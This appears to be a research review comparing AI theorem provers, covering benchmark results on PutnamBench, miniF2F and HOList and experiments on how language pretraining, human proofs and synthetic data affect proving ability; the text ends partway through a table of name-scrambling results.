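Provers with similar scores on miniF2F differ much more on PutnamBench. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the PutnamBench leaderboard from January 2026. Goedel-Prover-V2 trails Seed-Prover by 11.5 percentage points on miniF2F, but on PutnamBench it solved 86 problems to Seed-Prover's 329, a difference of 36 percentage points. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 47. ABEL, one of the best provers of 2024, solved 7 with 596 attempts at each problem.

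Provers have since solved every problem on this benchmark too. By January, Seed-Prover's successor had solved 581 of the 672 problems, and Aleph, a prover from the company Logical Intelligence, had solved 668. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that Aleph solved the last of them in August, at an average cost of $74 and about six hours per problem. Aleph also found 28 formal statements that didn't match the English originals, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted its corrections.

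General language models can now do the same without a specialized prover. Moalla and colleagues' system, h1, gives a model a Lean file to edit, shows it the errors after every edit and sends the finished proof to a checker. If the checker rejects the proof, the model summarizes what it has learned and continues. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 problems in one run each and the other two with extra attempts. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model with public weights, it solved 598 for about a dollar each.

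Models may have read English solutions to the older problems, so the 12 problems of the December 2025 competition are a cleaner test. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two systems that solved all 12 and a third that solved 11. Moalla and colleagues also solved all 12 with GPT-5.2, which they chose because it predates the problems or their solutions.

Kripner and Straka say that NanoProof does not reach the level of Putnam or Olympiad problems, despite its training on a large amount of mathematical text. An isolated prover of similar strength would probably score close to zero on PutnamBench.

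### Olympiad problems and planning in English

Between 2024 and 2026, formal provers went from solving part of an International Mathematical Olympiad paper to solving all of it. In 2024 AlphaProof proved three of the six problems, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. In 2025 *Aristotle* (2025), from Harmonic, produced formal solutions to five of the six, and Seed-Prover also reached a gold-medal score. In 2026 several systems solved all six. Moalla and colleagues did so with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for about $8 per problem, whereas AlphaProof had needed two to three days of extra training for each proof.

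In Aristotle, English helps during the proof as well as in training. The system first writes an informal proof and breaks it into lemmas short enough to prove almost directly. It translates the lemmas into Lean, corrects the translations using Lean's error messages, and passes them to a tree search much like AlphaProof's. The search network can use the informal proof as input when it picks tactics. If the main theorem is still unproved after the search, Aristotle keeps the lemmas it has proved, rewrites the rest of the plan and tries again.

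An isolated prover could also split a theorem into lemmas, but it would have to invent them in formal language, with no record of how people plan a proof. *Aristotle* doesn't report how much the English plan adds to the score. Harmonic's team says the search alone can prove many challenging Olympiad problems, so the plan isn't always needed. But that search also starts from a pretrained language model.

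Even these problems are becoming too easy. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder set of Olympiad-style problems, of which general models solve less than 10% in a single attempt. The same models solved 70% when they used a framework that splits problems into parts and checks each part in Lean. A specialized system of gold-medal standard had solved 48%.

### The Riemann hypothesis

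By the autumn of 2026, AI could formally prove results harder than competition problems. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's general language model, and the Lean community certified it in November. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collected the first accounts of how the proof was made. Alpöge and Claude worked on it for months. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the Lean code. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

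The formal statement was already in Mathlib, so anyone could give an isolated prover the same goal. The hard part would be the 50 years of number theory behind the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities note that Alpöge's code depends directly only on Mathlib, so its 17 million lines had to include whatever theory Mathlib lacked. Claude could learn from the mathematical literature, but an isolated prover would have to rediscover the theory or find a route that nobody knows.

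The proof is weaker evidence of what an AI prover can do alone, since an expert guided the work throughout. The results OpenAI released in October are stronger evidence, because most of them came from a single prompt. But Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) found Lean code with only about 45% of the 722 papers, and as of mid-November nobody had yet run the necessary checks on all of that code.

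### Where high scores do not carry over

Specialized provers can fail badly on mathematics that is missing from Mathlib. For *LAMP*, Srinivasan and Patawar (2026) wrote 90 theorems about sequences of symbols, which Mathlib doesn't cover, and gave every system the same notes on the definitions. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's smaller model proved eight and Goedel-Prover-V2 proved one. Kimi K2.6, a general model, proved 53 with no special tools and 87 with tools and a planning step.

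The result for Goedel-Prover-V2 probably exaggerates the problem. To check that the prover was working, Srinivasan and Patawar ran it on ten miniF2F problems. It solved two, which they took as a sign that the setup was sound. But a prover that solves 88% of miniF2F with 32 attempts should do much better than two in ten, even with one attempt, so the setup may have held it back. The general model's ability to read and use unfamiliar definitions is still striking, and a prover that had seen only one formal library might lack it.

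General models have done poorly on some formal tasks as well. *S2N-BIGNUM-BENCH* (Rao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,284 statements from the HOL Light proofs behind Amazon's cryptographic code. Many are claims that a particular sequence of processor instructions computes the right number. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex proved between 4.4% and 5.3% of the statements. This is a low starting point, because the model had one attempt at each statement, saw little more than the statement itself and couldn't run HOL Light. A prover trained from scratch in HOL Light might compete on this test, but nobody appears to have tried one.

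### How many years behind

The closest match in scores is between NanoProof (October 2026) and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 (August 2024), a lag of about two years. However, NanoProof is not isolated, and the lag may be due entirely to its tiny budget.

No isolated prover has a published miniF2F score as high as GPT-f's 24.6% from 2021, so the lag judged by published scores is at least five years. This estimate is fragile because GPT-f's score corresponds to 60 problems, and the fixed list of tactics solves 44. An existing isolated prover might solve the 16 more needed to match GPT-f if somebody adapted it to the test.

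Olympiad problems give a firmer bound on the lag. AlphaProof proved three in July 2024, and no isolated prover for general mathematics has been reported to prove one since, so the lag is nearly two and a half years so far. It is unlikely that an existing isolated prover could prove one without anyone having noticed, since NanoProof can't. But the estimated lag will grow by a year every year as long as nobody builds a large isolated prover, whether or not such a prover would work.

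### Compute, data and researchers

More compute explains part of the widening. Logical Intelligence first ran Aleph with a limit of $100 per problem and solved 500 of the 672. A second run on the unsolved problems, with a $300 limit, added 137, and a third with a $1,000 limit added 31, although 12 of those 31 also had their statements corrected. Spending more on the same prover raised its score from 74% to 99%. Isolated provers have had tiny budgets by comparison, but anyone with enough money could remove this difference.

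Money alone would not remove the difference in data. AlphaProof had thousands of times as many practice statements as DeepHOL Zero, but a language model produced nearly all of them, so a prover trained from scratch can't use them. The developers of such a prover would need either many more statements written by people or a system that invents good ones on its own.

The imbalance in research effort is just as large. None of the 15 entries on the January 2026 PutnamBench leaderboard is an isolated prover. Even the one named Self-play Theorem Prover builds on a language model. One practical reason, according to Kripner and Straka, is that a team can apply a general language model to Lean as it is, whereas a search-based prover needs specially prepared data and a close connection to the proof assistant before it can run. Nobody had released a complete system of that kind before NanoProof.

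Provers built on language models, unlike isolated provers, also benefit from work unrelated to proving. On 23 theorems at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam, Moalla and colleagues' loop solved nine with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 13 with Opus 4.8 and 14 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The loop stayed the same, and AI companies paid to develop the better models because those models have many other uses.

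AlphaProof is a useful case because it had compute, data and a large team. On 100 formalized research conjectures with known solutions, it solved 50. Moalla and colleagues solved 64 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, for less than $5 per problem, and 78 with GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that reasoning in words gives general models something that AlphaProof's search did not provide. The comparison isn't clean, since the general models are about two years newer and nobody has published a retrained AlphaProof. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether search with small models can keep up with large language models at equal compute.

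## HOList: learning with and without human proofs

HOList has scores for provers trained from scratch but apparently none for provers built on language models, the reverse of miniF2F. It therefore can't measure the gap between the two groups, but it can measure one part of that gap, the value of human proofs. Bansal and colleagues trained the same network with and without the human proofs in HOL Light's library. The version trained with them proved 59.9% of the validation theorems, and the version trained without them, DeepHOL Zero, proved 56.3%.

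### How DeepHOL Zero finds its first proofs

DeepHOL Zero learns by expert iteration. Up to 2,000 copies of the search program try to prove theorems from the training set, with five minutes for each attempt, and they regularly switch to the latest version of the network.

Training is hard to start because a network with random weights ranks the roughly 10,000 available premises at random. Tactics therefore seldom receive the premises they need, and training can stall for lack of new proofs.

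Bansal and colleagues' remedy was to fill part of each premise list with a method from search engines called tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency). It treats the goal as a query and the library's theorems as documents, and it favours theorems that share rare symbols with the goal. Each formula becomes a list of numbers, r, with one entry for each symbol in the vocabulary. In the version they chose, the entry is 0 if the formula lacks symbol i, and otherwise it is

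idf(i) = log(N / nᵢ),

where N is the number of theorems in the library and nᵢ is the number that contain the symbol. The similarity between a goal G and a premise P is then

s(G, P) = r(G) · r(P) / (‖r(G)‖ ‖r(P)‖),

which is 1 if the two formulas contain exactly the same symbols and 0 if they share none.

Suppose a library has 10,000 theorems, of which 5,000 contain a plus sign and ten contain the symbol for an orthogonal matrix. The plus sign has a weight of log 2, or about 0.7, and the matrix symbol has a weight of log 1,000, or about 6.9. The product multiplies a shared symbol's weight in the goal by its weight in the premise, so sharing the matrix symbol adds about a hundred times as much as sharing the plus sign.

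This is a crude guide. When Bansal and colleagues compared its suggestions with the premises in human proofs, the top 16 contained only 15% of those premises on average, and the top 128 contained 31%. The program alternates between these suggestions and the network's own choices. It also ignores a random tenth of the goal's symbols on each attempt, so that repeated attempts get different suggestions.

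Since most suggested premises are useless, the method works only if tactics still succeed when given irrelevant ones. The researchers tested this by adding random premises to steps from human proofs. The tactic MESON, which runs a general logic solver, still succeeded 97% of the time with four extra premises and 87% with eight, but only 6% with 32. Tactics that rewrite a goal using equations were less affected and gave the same result 73% of the time with 32 extra premises. The prover can therefore try several suggested premises in one step, but not dozens.

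The network also has to avoid learning from the useless guesses. After each successful proof, the program reruns every step, leaving out one premise at a time, and permanently drops any premise that makes no difference. The dropped premises become negative examples, so the network ranks them lower and the program tries others.

### The scores

The table gives the share of the 3,225 validation theorems that each prover proved. The early networks read formulas as text, while the later ones read them as graphs that link each expression to its parts.

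| Training data | Network reads formulas as | tf-idf suggestions | Final score | Proved at any time during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proofs | text | no | 32.65% | – |
| Human proofs | graphs | no | 49.95% | – |
| Human proofs and own proofs | text | no | 38.9% | not reported |
| Human proofs and own proofs | graphs | no | 59.5% | 68.2% |
| Human proofs and own proofs | graphs | yes | 59.9% | 69.1% |
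| Own proofs | graphs | no | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| Own proofs (DeepHOL Zero) | graphs | yes | 56.3% | 64.2% |

The two runs with tf-idf suggestions give the cleanest comparison, because they differ only in whether the network also learned from human proofs. The gap between them is 3.6 percentage points, or about 116 theorems. Bansal and colleagues report a single figure for each setup, so it is unclear how much the gap would vary across repeated runs.

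The last column counts a theorem as proved if any version of the network proved it during training. The published settings imply more than 200,000 attempts over a full run, or about 60 for each validation theorem. By this count the gap is 4.9 points, so it remains even when both provers get many more attempts.

DeepHOL Zero also beat the best prover trained only on human proofs, by 6.4 points, but this comparison is less even. That prover, built by Paliwal and colleagues, tried five tactics at each goal. DeepHOL Zero could attempt up to 20 steps per goal in its final test and had a slightly deeper network, which may explain some of its lead.

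The network's design mattered more than the human proofs. Switching from text to graphs raised the score of the provers trained only on human proofs by 17 points, without adding any new proofs to the training data.

### What the suggestions contributed

Without human proofs or tf-idf suggestions, training stalled almost at once, and the final score was 7.0%. This is hardly better than using no learning. In the original HOList paper, Bansal and colleagues called one of HOL Light's built-in tactics on every validation theorem, without premises, and it proved 6.1%. The run with human proofs barely needed the suggestions, because those proofs already showed which premises were useful.

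Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the suggestions mattered only at the start. They proved about 20% of the training theorems by combining tf-idf premises with randomly chosen tactics, then used these proofs to start a new run without suggestions. The run did not stall, but it never reached DeepHOL Zero's level. A prover without human proofs evidently benefits from trying unfamiliar premises throughout its training.

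In another run, tf-idf, a fixed formula designed by people, chose all the premises, and the network learned only which tactics to use. This prover proved 43% of the validation theorems at some point in training, compared with 64.2% for DeepHOL Zero. Learning to choose premises therefore added 21 percentage points, but the prover without it still proved two thirds as many theorems as DeepHOL Zero.

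### What it cost

DeepHOL Zero trained for five days on eight Nvidia V100 chips, or 40 chip-days. At the V100's top speed of 125 trillion operations per second, that is 4.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. By the same calculation, NanoProof used almost as much (3.8 × 10²⁰), HyperTree Proof Search about 80 times as much and AlphaProof about 56,000 times as much.

The V100 reaches that speed only with low-precision numbers. If the training used ordinary 32-bit numbers, the total would be nearer 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

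These figures leave out the 25 years of processor time spent searching for proofs, which would add only about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP even at 100 billion operations per second. The processors were still the harder part to supply. The network makes a prediction in a few milliseconds, but a single tactic in HOL Light can take half a second, so the researchers needed 2,000 processors.

This requirement may help explain why nobody has followed up on the experiment. Lamont, Norrish and colleagues (2024), in *BAIT*, a software framework for comparing provers across proof assistants, reported that they lacked the computing power to test provers extensively on HOList. Nobody appears to have rerun DeepHOL Zero with more compute, so it is unknown whether the 3.6-point gap would shrink.

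### What people still supplied

Both runs used human-written theorem statements, in the order people had proved them, and 41 human-programmed tactics. The experiment removed only the human proofs, and other results on HOList suggest that the remaining human input helped the prover a lot.

Even variable names help the prover. Paliwal and colleagues replaced every variable name with x in their network's input, while keeping different variables distinct so that the formulas' meaning didn't change. The score fell from 49.95% to 37.36%. Mathematicians tend to use the same letters for the same kinds of object, and the network had evidently learned to rely on this habit. The loss of 12.6 points is more than three times the loss from removing human proofs. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different training, but it shows that statements alone reflect a good deal of human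 practice.

The order of the library helps too. Paliwal and colleagues' best network found proofs that averaged only 1.93 steps. When the library already contains the right lemma, the prover often only has to find it and pass it to a powerful tactic. A prover that had to build its own library would need to invent the lemma first. Bansal and colleagues treat proposing new statements as a separate problem, which they did not attempt.

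Human proofs also had a small influence on the design of DeepHOL Zero. The researchers considered three versions of tf-idf and picked the one whose suggestions best matched human proofs. This choice affected one formula rather than the network's training data, so it probably explains little of the score. A strict attempt to learn without human proofs would still have to choose the formula another way.

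The gap may also be small because both provers had the same limits. Both ran a simple breadth-first search, and their networks used only the conclusion of each goal, not its assumptions. If these limits kept both provers from finding long proofs, human examples of long proofs could not help much. The same examples might help a stronger prover more.

The 3.6 points therefore measure how much human proofs add when human statements, lemmas and tactics are already available. Neither prover was trained on prose, so the figure does not show how much internet text adds.

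### TacticZero in HOL4

TacticZero also learned without human proofs. Wu and colleagues limited its premises in advance to earlier theorems from the parts of the library referenced in the goal, rather than using a fixed formula to suggest them.

TacticZero also learns how to search, whereas DeepHOL Zero follows a fixed procedure. TacticZero keeps several sets of open goals, and proving every goal in any one set completes the proof. Its network scores each goal by how easy it looks and adds up the scores in each set. It picks a set at random, favouring those with high totals, and chooses a tactic for the first goal in it. If an approach goes badly, it can return to an older set.

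The network learns from rewards. The prover gets 5 points for a proof, or 15 if it has rarely proved that theorem before, and loses 5 for a failed attempt. It also gets small rewards for closing subgoals. When it fails at a theorem it once proved, the program takes it through one of its recent successful proofs again.

With ten seconds per theorem, TacticZero proved 132 of the 268 test theorems, or 49%. Wu and colleagues compared it with hammers, which pass a goal to a general automatic prover and translate the answer back. The best single prover, E, proved 68 when given all available premises. Three such provers together, with a learned method for selecting premises, proved 112. TacticZero found 71 proofs that this combination missed, and the combination found 51 that TacticZero missed. When the researchers replaced the learned search with fixed strategies, the best of these proved 116 theorems,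 16 fewer than the learned search.

These results took two weeks on an Nvidia P100, which is at most about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or a seventeenth of DeepHOL Zero's total. The 49% would be lower on HOL4's whole library, because the test included only theorems known to be provable with the tactics. Wu and colleagues also didn't train a version on human proofs, so TacticZero doesn't provide a second estimate of how much those proofs help.

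Lamont and colleagues later reran TacticZero on 1,185 of the theorems with a different version of the part of the network that converts formulas into numbers. The original version had been trained only to reproduce formulas, while the replacement had first been trained to predict which theorems are useful premises for a goal. The share of validation theorems proved in one attempt rose from 43.0% to 64.6%.

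The new network was better at matching related formulas. For the statement that s is a subset of t exactly when s ∪ t = t, the original network's closest match was a theorem about surjective functions. The new network's closest match was another test for subsets, that s is a subset of t exactly when removing t from s leaves nothing.

However, the new network was pretrained on HOL4's records of which theorems depend on which, and those records come from human proofs. Lamont and colleagues excluded the goals they used to train and test TacticZero, but the network still learned from human choices of premises elsewhere in the library. The improved prover therefore used more human input than the original. A different type of network with the same pretraining scored 63.3%, so the pretraining may have mattered more than the type of network. No run separates the benefit of human choices from the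 benefit of a better way to represent formulas.

### Language models in HOL Light

No prover built on a language model appears to have a published HOList score. Lamont and colleagues' 2024 overview of provers lists pretrained language models for Lean and Isabelle but none for HOL Light.

Scores from other libraries are a poor substitute for a direct comparison, because each prover faced different theorems with different tactics. Zheng and colleagues mention HOList's 59.9% alongside 56.2% for GPT-f on Metamath's library and 48.4% for another language-model prover on Lean's, but HOList's higher score doesn't show that provers without internet text were ahead at the time. A library score may also say little about performance on other problems, since GPT-f proved only 1.3% of miniF2F in Metamath.

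DeepHOL's skill carries over to similar material. An early version trained on human proofs proved 752 of a sample of 2,000 theorems from the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the same share as on its validation set.

Language models have done badly on recent tests in HOL Light, but the conditions were very different from HOList's. As described above, GPT-5.3-Codex proved about 5% of the statements about Amazon's cryptographic code. One of those statements is that "p or not q" equals "not (not p and q)", a basic law of logic applied to machine words. Rao and colleagues print a short proof that rewrites the statement with two library theorems, WORD_NOT_AND and WORD_NOT_NOT. The model would have to produce such names from memory, because its prompt contained only the statement and one worked example. DeepHOL Zero, by contrast, chooses premises from a list and can try many steps before it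 finds a proof.

Models also have trouble with HOL Light's syntax. In *ITPEVAL*, Wu, George and Anandkumar (2026) asked five general models to translate files between four proof assistants, with one attempt and no chance to test the result. When the target was HOL Light, the system accepted GPT-5.5's statements 80.9% of the time, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 25.1% of the time, and those of each of the other three models less than 4% of the time. The most common failure was code that resembled HOL Light but didn't parse. DeepHOL can't make this mistake because it picks from a fixed set of tactics.

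The five models succeeded in only about 5% of their attempts to translate complete proofs into HOL Light, even though they could see a working proof in another system. A single error made the whole file fail, and files from real libraries contained 21 lemmas on average. Across all four systems, GPT-5.5, the strongest model, translated 29.7% of the proof files that defined everything they needed but only 5.2% of those that relied on real libraries. This difference suggests that unfamiliar libraries were a larger obstacle than the logic.

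Results from Isabelle, a related proof assistant, show how much better language models can do with training, repeated attempts or access to the checker. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) describes a prover that proved 341 of 660 theorems (52%) about seL4, an operating-system kernel, with up to 256 attempts at each. These are low-level software proofs, somewhat like those in Amazon's library.

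General models working as agents have gone further. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes how ChatGPT 5.2 and then Claude Opus 4.6 formalized a standard topology textbook in about a month. A script restarted the model whenever it stopped, and a person occasionally redirected it. ChatGPT wrote all the definitions and theorems but left many proofs for later, and Claude completed the 51 that were still missing.

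Topology is also one of HOList's main subjects, so a current agent that could run HOL Light and search its library would probably beat the 59.9% record. But HOL Light's human proofs have been public for years, and the agent's model may well have been trained on the proofs of the validation theorems. Rao and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in their test by rewriting statements with every type spelled out, which worked for about 70% of the statements. A fair comparison with DeepHOL Zero would need new theorems that neither system could have been trained on.

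## Experiments that add or remove language pretraining

The most direct way to measure how much pretraining on text helps a prover is to vary the pretraining and keep everything else fixed. The clearest comparison of this kind is still OpenAI's test of the original GPT-f, which proved theorems in Metamath. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) trained the same network from random weights and after pretraining on up to 276 billion tokens of text. At the larger of the two network sizes they compared, pretraining raised the share of theorems proved from 31.6% to 42.6%.

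### Web text and GPT-f

In Metamath, which has no tactics, each proof step applies an earlier theorem and specifies what to substitute for its variables. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, for example, a prover can use the theorem that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. Matching the theorem to the goal shows that A is 3 + 2 and C is 5, but the prover has to come up with 4 + 1 for B. A language model can generate such a term, which is why Polu and Sutskever wanted to try one.

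Every version of the network then trained on the same set of about three million proof steps from Metamath's library, plus 400 machine-made exercises in arithmetic and algebra. The researchers tested each version on about 1,000 held-out theorems, with four searches per theorem. The version that was not pretrained on text was a knowledge-isolated prover except for its vocabulary of word fragments, which came from GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model at the time.

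| Text read before the proofs | 160 million parameters | 700 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.96% | 31.58% |
| General web text | 32.34% | 39.61% |
| General web text, then code | 33.61% | 41.55% |
| General web text, then mathematics and code | 34.79% | 42.56% |

The general web text came to 260 billion tokens. The mathematics-heavy corpus added 16 billion, split equally among GitHub code, mathematics papers, and questions and answers from Math StackExchange. For the larger network, general text accounted for 8.03 of the 10.98 points gained, or 73%, and the mathematics-heavy corpus accounted for the rest. For the smaller network, general text accounted for 58% of the gain.

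Per token, the mathematics-heavy corpus improved the larger network about six times as much as general text did. But it always came second, after the network had trained on a large amount of general text, and nobody tested the mathematics-heavy corpus alone. The comparison therefore doesn't show what either corpus would achieve without the other.

Code accounts for much of the second gain. When the researchers used only code for the last 16 billion tokens, the larger network kept 1.94 of the 2.95 points. They took the remaining difference as a hint that the network learns more than syntax from text, but the difference is only about ten theorems in a thousand, too few to be strong evidence.

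Pretraining on text also increased the benefit of a larger network. Going from 160 to 700 million parameters added 2.6 points without pretraining and 7.8 points with it, and the small pretrained network beat the large one trained from scratch. Metamath's library is tiny by machine learning standards, and a large network soon starts to memorize it. Polu and Sutskever stopped each run when its predictions on held-out proofs stopped improving, which took about 18 passes over the data for the network trained from scratch. The pretrained network processed about 16 times as many tokens in total and so used far more compute, but more passes over the same proofs would probably not have helped the network trained from scratch.

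Polu and Sutskever tried expert iteration, which trains a network on new proofs it has found, only on networks pretrained on text. Two rounds raised the small network's score from 34.8% to 40.7%, about as large a gain as pretraining had produced. The large network gained 4.7 points, less than half its gain from pretraining. Expert iteration might also have helped a network without pretraining, but whether it would have narrowed the gap is unknown.

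These were also early scores. By 2022, a prover from Lample and colleagues could prove 82.6% of a held-out set from the same library, and the benefit of pretraining on text may be quite different for a prover at 30% than for one at 80%.

### PACT: more data from the same proofs

A year after GPT-f, *Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Han, Rute and colleagues, 2021) tested a way to get more training data out of a formal library. The method relies on the fact that every Lean proof exists in two forms. A person writes a short list of tactics, and Lean expands it into a proof term, the complete low-level expression that the kernel checks. The term contains everything the tactics found automatically, including premises that the person never typed.

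The method, called PACT, turns these proof terms into nine kinds of exercise. In one, the network fills in a missing piece of a term. In others, it predicts the next lemma, the premises a step uses, or the theorem's name.

Han and colleagues used a network of 837 million parameters, pretrained on general English text and then on 72 billion tokens from GPT-f's mathematics-heavy corpus. After further training on human tactics alone, it proved 32.2% of 3,071 held-out theorems from Mathlib. With the exercises added to that training, it proved 48.4%. The 16-point gain required no more text, and a prover at level 3 of human input, which learns from human proofs but no prose, could use the same exercises.

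The exercises helped partly by delaying memorization. The network could train on 71 billion tokens before it began to overfit, compared with one billion when it trained on tactics alone. To check whether this was the whole explanation, the researchers tried the usual remedy for overfitting, randomly switching off parts of the network during training. That gave only 33.6%, so the content of the exercises must have mattered too.

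In another set of runs, Han and colleagues left out the mathematics-heavy corpus. They could test only one of these provers on actual theorems, and that one had trained on seven of the nine exercises.

| Text read first | Human tactics only | Tactics and seven exercises |
|---|---|---|
| General English text | not measured | 40.4% |
| General English text, then mathematics and code | 32.2% | 46.0% |

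The mathematical text added 5.6 points when the prover also trained on the exercises, and the exercises added 13.8 when it also trained on the text. Training on the exercises without the text beat training on the text without the exercises by eight points, so the formal library was the more useful source for this prover.

Even the weakest starting model in PACT's runs had been pretrained on general English, so PACT can't show how a network with random weights would perform. By GPT-f's figures, general text provides most of the benefit of pretraining.

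The two provers that scored 40.4% and 32.2% in these runs predicted human tactics equally well, both with a prediction loss of 1.02. Prediction loss alone can therefore be a misleading measure of how many theorems a network will prove.

Nobody appears to have repeated GPT-f's comparison with a modern prover. Kripner and Straka tried adding 64 million tokens of Lean code to NanoProof's training, between the web text and the Mathlib proofs. They saw no improvement and left the code out, and they acknowledge that they lacked the compute for proper comparisons of this sort. Google DeepMind compared training from random weights with training from a pretrained model for AlphaGeometry 2, but only for geometry.

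### Exercises with no mathematics in them

If part of the benefit of pretraining on text is general practice at handling symbols, synthetic data might provide it too. *LIME* (Wu, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) tested this on several proof assistants, using exercises that contain no mathematics.

Each exercise has three parts: a rule, a substitution and a result. The rule is a random string such as A \* A + B = C. The substitution assigns a string to each capital letter, for example a to A, b to B and d + e to C. Applying the substitution to the rule gives the result, a \* a + b = d + e. The network is given two of the parts and has to produce the third. The symbols change roles between examples, so memorizing them doesn't help. Inferring the substitution from the rule and the result is close to what a Metamath step requires.

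This training took two hours on a single GPU. The researchers then trained the network on human proofs and measured how often its output exactly matched what the human author had written.

- In Isabelle, it predicted a missing intermediate statement 26.9% of the time, up from 20.4% without the exercises.
- In Lean, it predicted the next lemma 29.8% of the time, up from 15.8%, although none of the tested lemmas had appeared in its training.
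- On statements from HOList, its success at completing equations rose from 46.3% to 51.7%.
- In Metamath, its accuracy on the next proof step rose from 67.7% to 69.1%.

Pretraining on natural language did worse in the paper's one comparison. A network that first learned to translate English into German, using 40 times as much computation as the exercises took, scored 17.2% on the Isabelle task, below the network with no pretraining. This doesn't contradict GPT-f's results, because a translation corpus is narrow and contains little mathematics.

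The larger limitation is that LIME's figures count exact matches with what a human author wrote, and the runs with PACT suggest that such figures poorly predict how many theorems a prover can prove. No experiment seems to have tested a LIME-trained network in a full proof search.

Later work makes it less clear that the exercises teach reasoning. Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, found that LIME gave on average 67% of the benefit of ordinary pretraining across six tasks. A much simpler exercise, based on removing repeated symbols from a string, gave 65%. Keeping only summary statistics of the trained weights still gave 39%. So a good part of the benefit of pretraining may come from sensible starting values for the weights, which have nothing to do with language or logic.

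Several groups returned to the idea in 2026, aiming to improve performance on language rather than proof. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) generated derivations from 247 rules of logic and trained a small network on 2.5 billion tokens of them before 100 billion tokens of web text. It averaged 87.4% accuracy on 17 language tasks, compared with 77.3% for a network trained only on the web text. The researchers kept only tasks on which at least one network with a synthetic first stage had reached 80%, which favours such networks. The advantage in plain text prediction was about 1%.

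*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) found that data from cellular automata, grids of cells that update by simple rules, worked better than web text as a stage before ordinary pretraining. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reported that the benefits of such data persist after fine-tuning. The networks in these experiments were then trained on ordinary text, so the synthetic data supplemented human text rather than replacing it.

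### Self-play with zero data

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, the experiment mentioned earlier, uses no text. One network, the generator, writes programs, and another, the learner, predicts their output. This also removes most of the human design, because the generator has to find useful exercises, whereas in LIME a person chose them.

The generator writes programs for a tiny universal machine, which can in principle run any computation. The machine's language has eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts, and any sequence of these runs without an error.

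The difficult part is deciding which programs to reward. Rewarding output that is hard to predict would fail, because random noise is the hardest thing to predict and teaches nothing. Levine and colleagues instead compare two directions. One is the direction in which training on the new output would push the learner's weights, and the other is the direction in which they have moved over the second half of training so far. The reward is

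r = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ (θ_past − θ_now)⟩|,

where ∇L(y) is the gradient of the learner's loss on the output y, θ_past and θ_now are its weights halfway through training so far and at present, and P rescales each weight by its current step size. Output that the learner has mastered has almost no gradient, and noise pushes the weights in unrelated directions, so both earn little. Output that extends something the learner is already picking up earns the most.

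Within 512 rounds, the generator found programs that print the Fibonacci numbers and others that print powers of three. None of 164 million randomly drawn programs printed either sequence.

To measure progress on each kind of natural data, they took the learner's lowest loss at each level of compute and fitted the curve

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α).

Here L is the loss in bits per byte, C is the compute spent on self-play, E is the level where the loss would eventually settle, and A and α are constants that set the size and speed of the improvement.

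The researchers also tested on formal mathematics, using Metamath's library with the explanatory comments removed and the rest cut into 143,166 fragments of 255 bytes. The fitted α for this library was 0.129, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 26% of the loss above E, and halving that part takes about 215 times the compute. For comparison, they cite an exponent of 0.17 for networks trained directly on mathematical data, at which halving would take about 59 times the compute. The self-play learner would probably also settle at a higher loss than those networks, since it never learns facts specific to the data, such as which labels the library uses.

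Programs drawn at random from a fixed distribution that favours short ones gave much slower improvement than self-play. In a test with networks of a million parameters, the loss on Metamath was 7.39 bits per byte with random programs and 3.38 with self-play. Guessing uniformly among the 256 possible bytes would give a loss of 8. A universal language is evidently not enough without some way to pick out the useful programs. Random grammars, which a person designs, did better than self-play on text and code but worse on images and sound.

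The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate using the learner's average loss on web text and DNA, so human data slightly influenced training. No natural data changed the weights directly, and a few such settings can carry very little information about the world. Anyone who wanted strict isolation could choose the settings using formal mathematics alone.

The learner only predicted bytes of Metamath text, where much of what is predictable is spacing and repeated symbols. The networks also had fewer than 25 million parameters, and PACT has shown that models that predict equally well can differ greatly in their success at proving theorems. An obvious next step would be to train the learner on a formal library and use it in a proof search. The researchers did something similar with other data, and a network that began from self-play reached its final level on images after 421 million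 tokens, compared with 588 million from random weights, though the difference in loss had mostly disappeared by the end.

### Scrambling the names

Researchers can also keep the pretraining but make it less useful. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, did this with the Natural Number Game, a teaching game whose Lean exercises build up arithmetic from axioms. Poesia and colleagues tested Minimo on the same game.

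Li scrambled the names of all definitions, operators, axioms and theorems by replacing their characters with random ones. This removed clues such as the word "add" for addition but left the logic unchanged. Each of the 68 problems came with the renamed axioms, all earlier theorems and a short list of basic tactics, which left out the powerful ones that do algebra automatically. Li replaced each character with probability λ^2.5, where λ is a noise level between 0 and 1, so about one character in ten changes at λ = 0.4. Li used six noise levels and asked each model for five proofs per problem at each level.

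| Model | Type | p-value for a change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | general | 0.0001 |
| GPT-4o | general | 0.024 |
| GPT-5 | reasoning | 0.086 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 0.157 |
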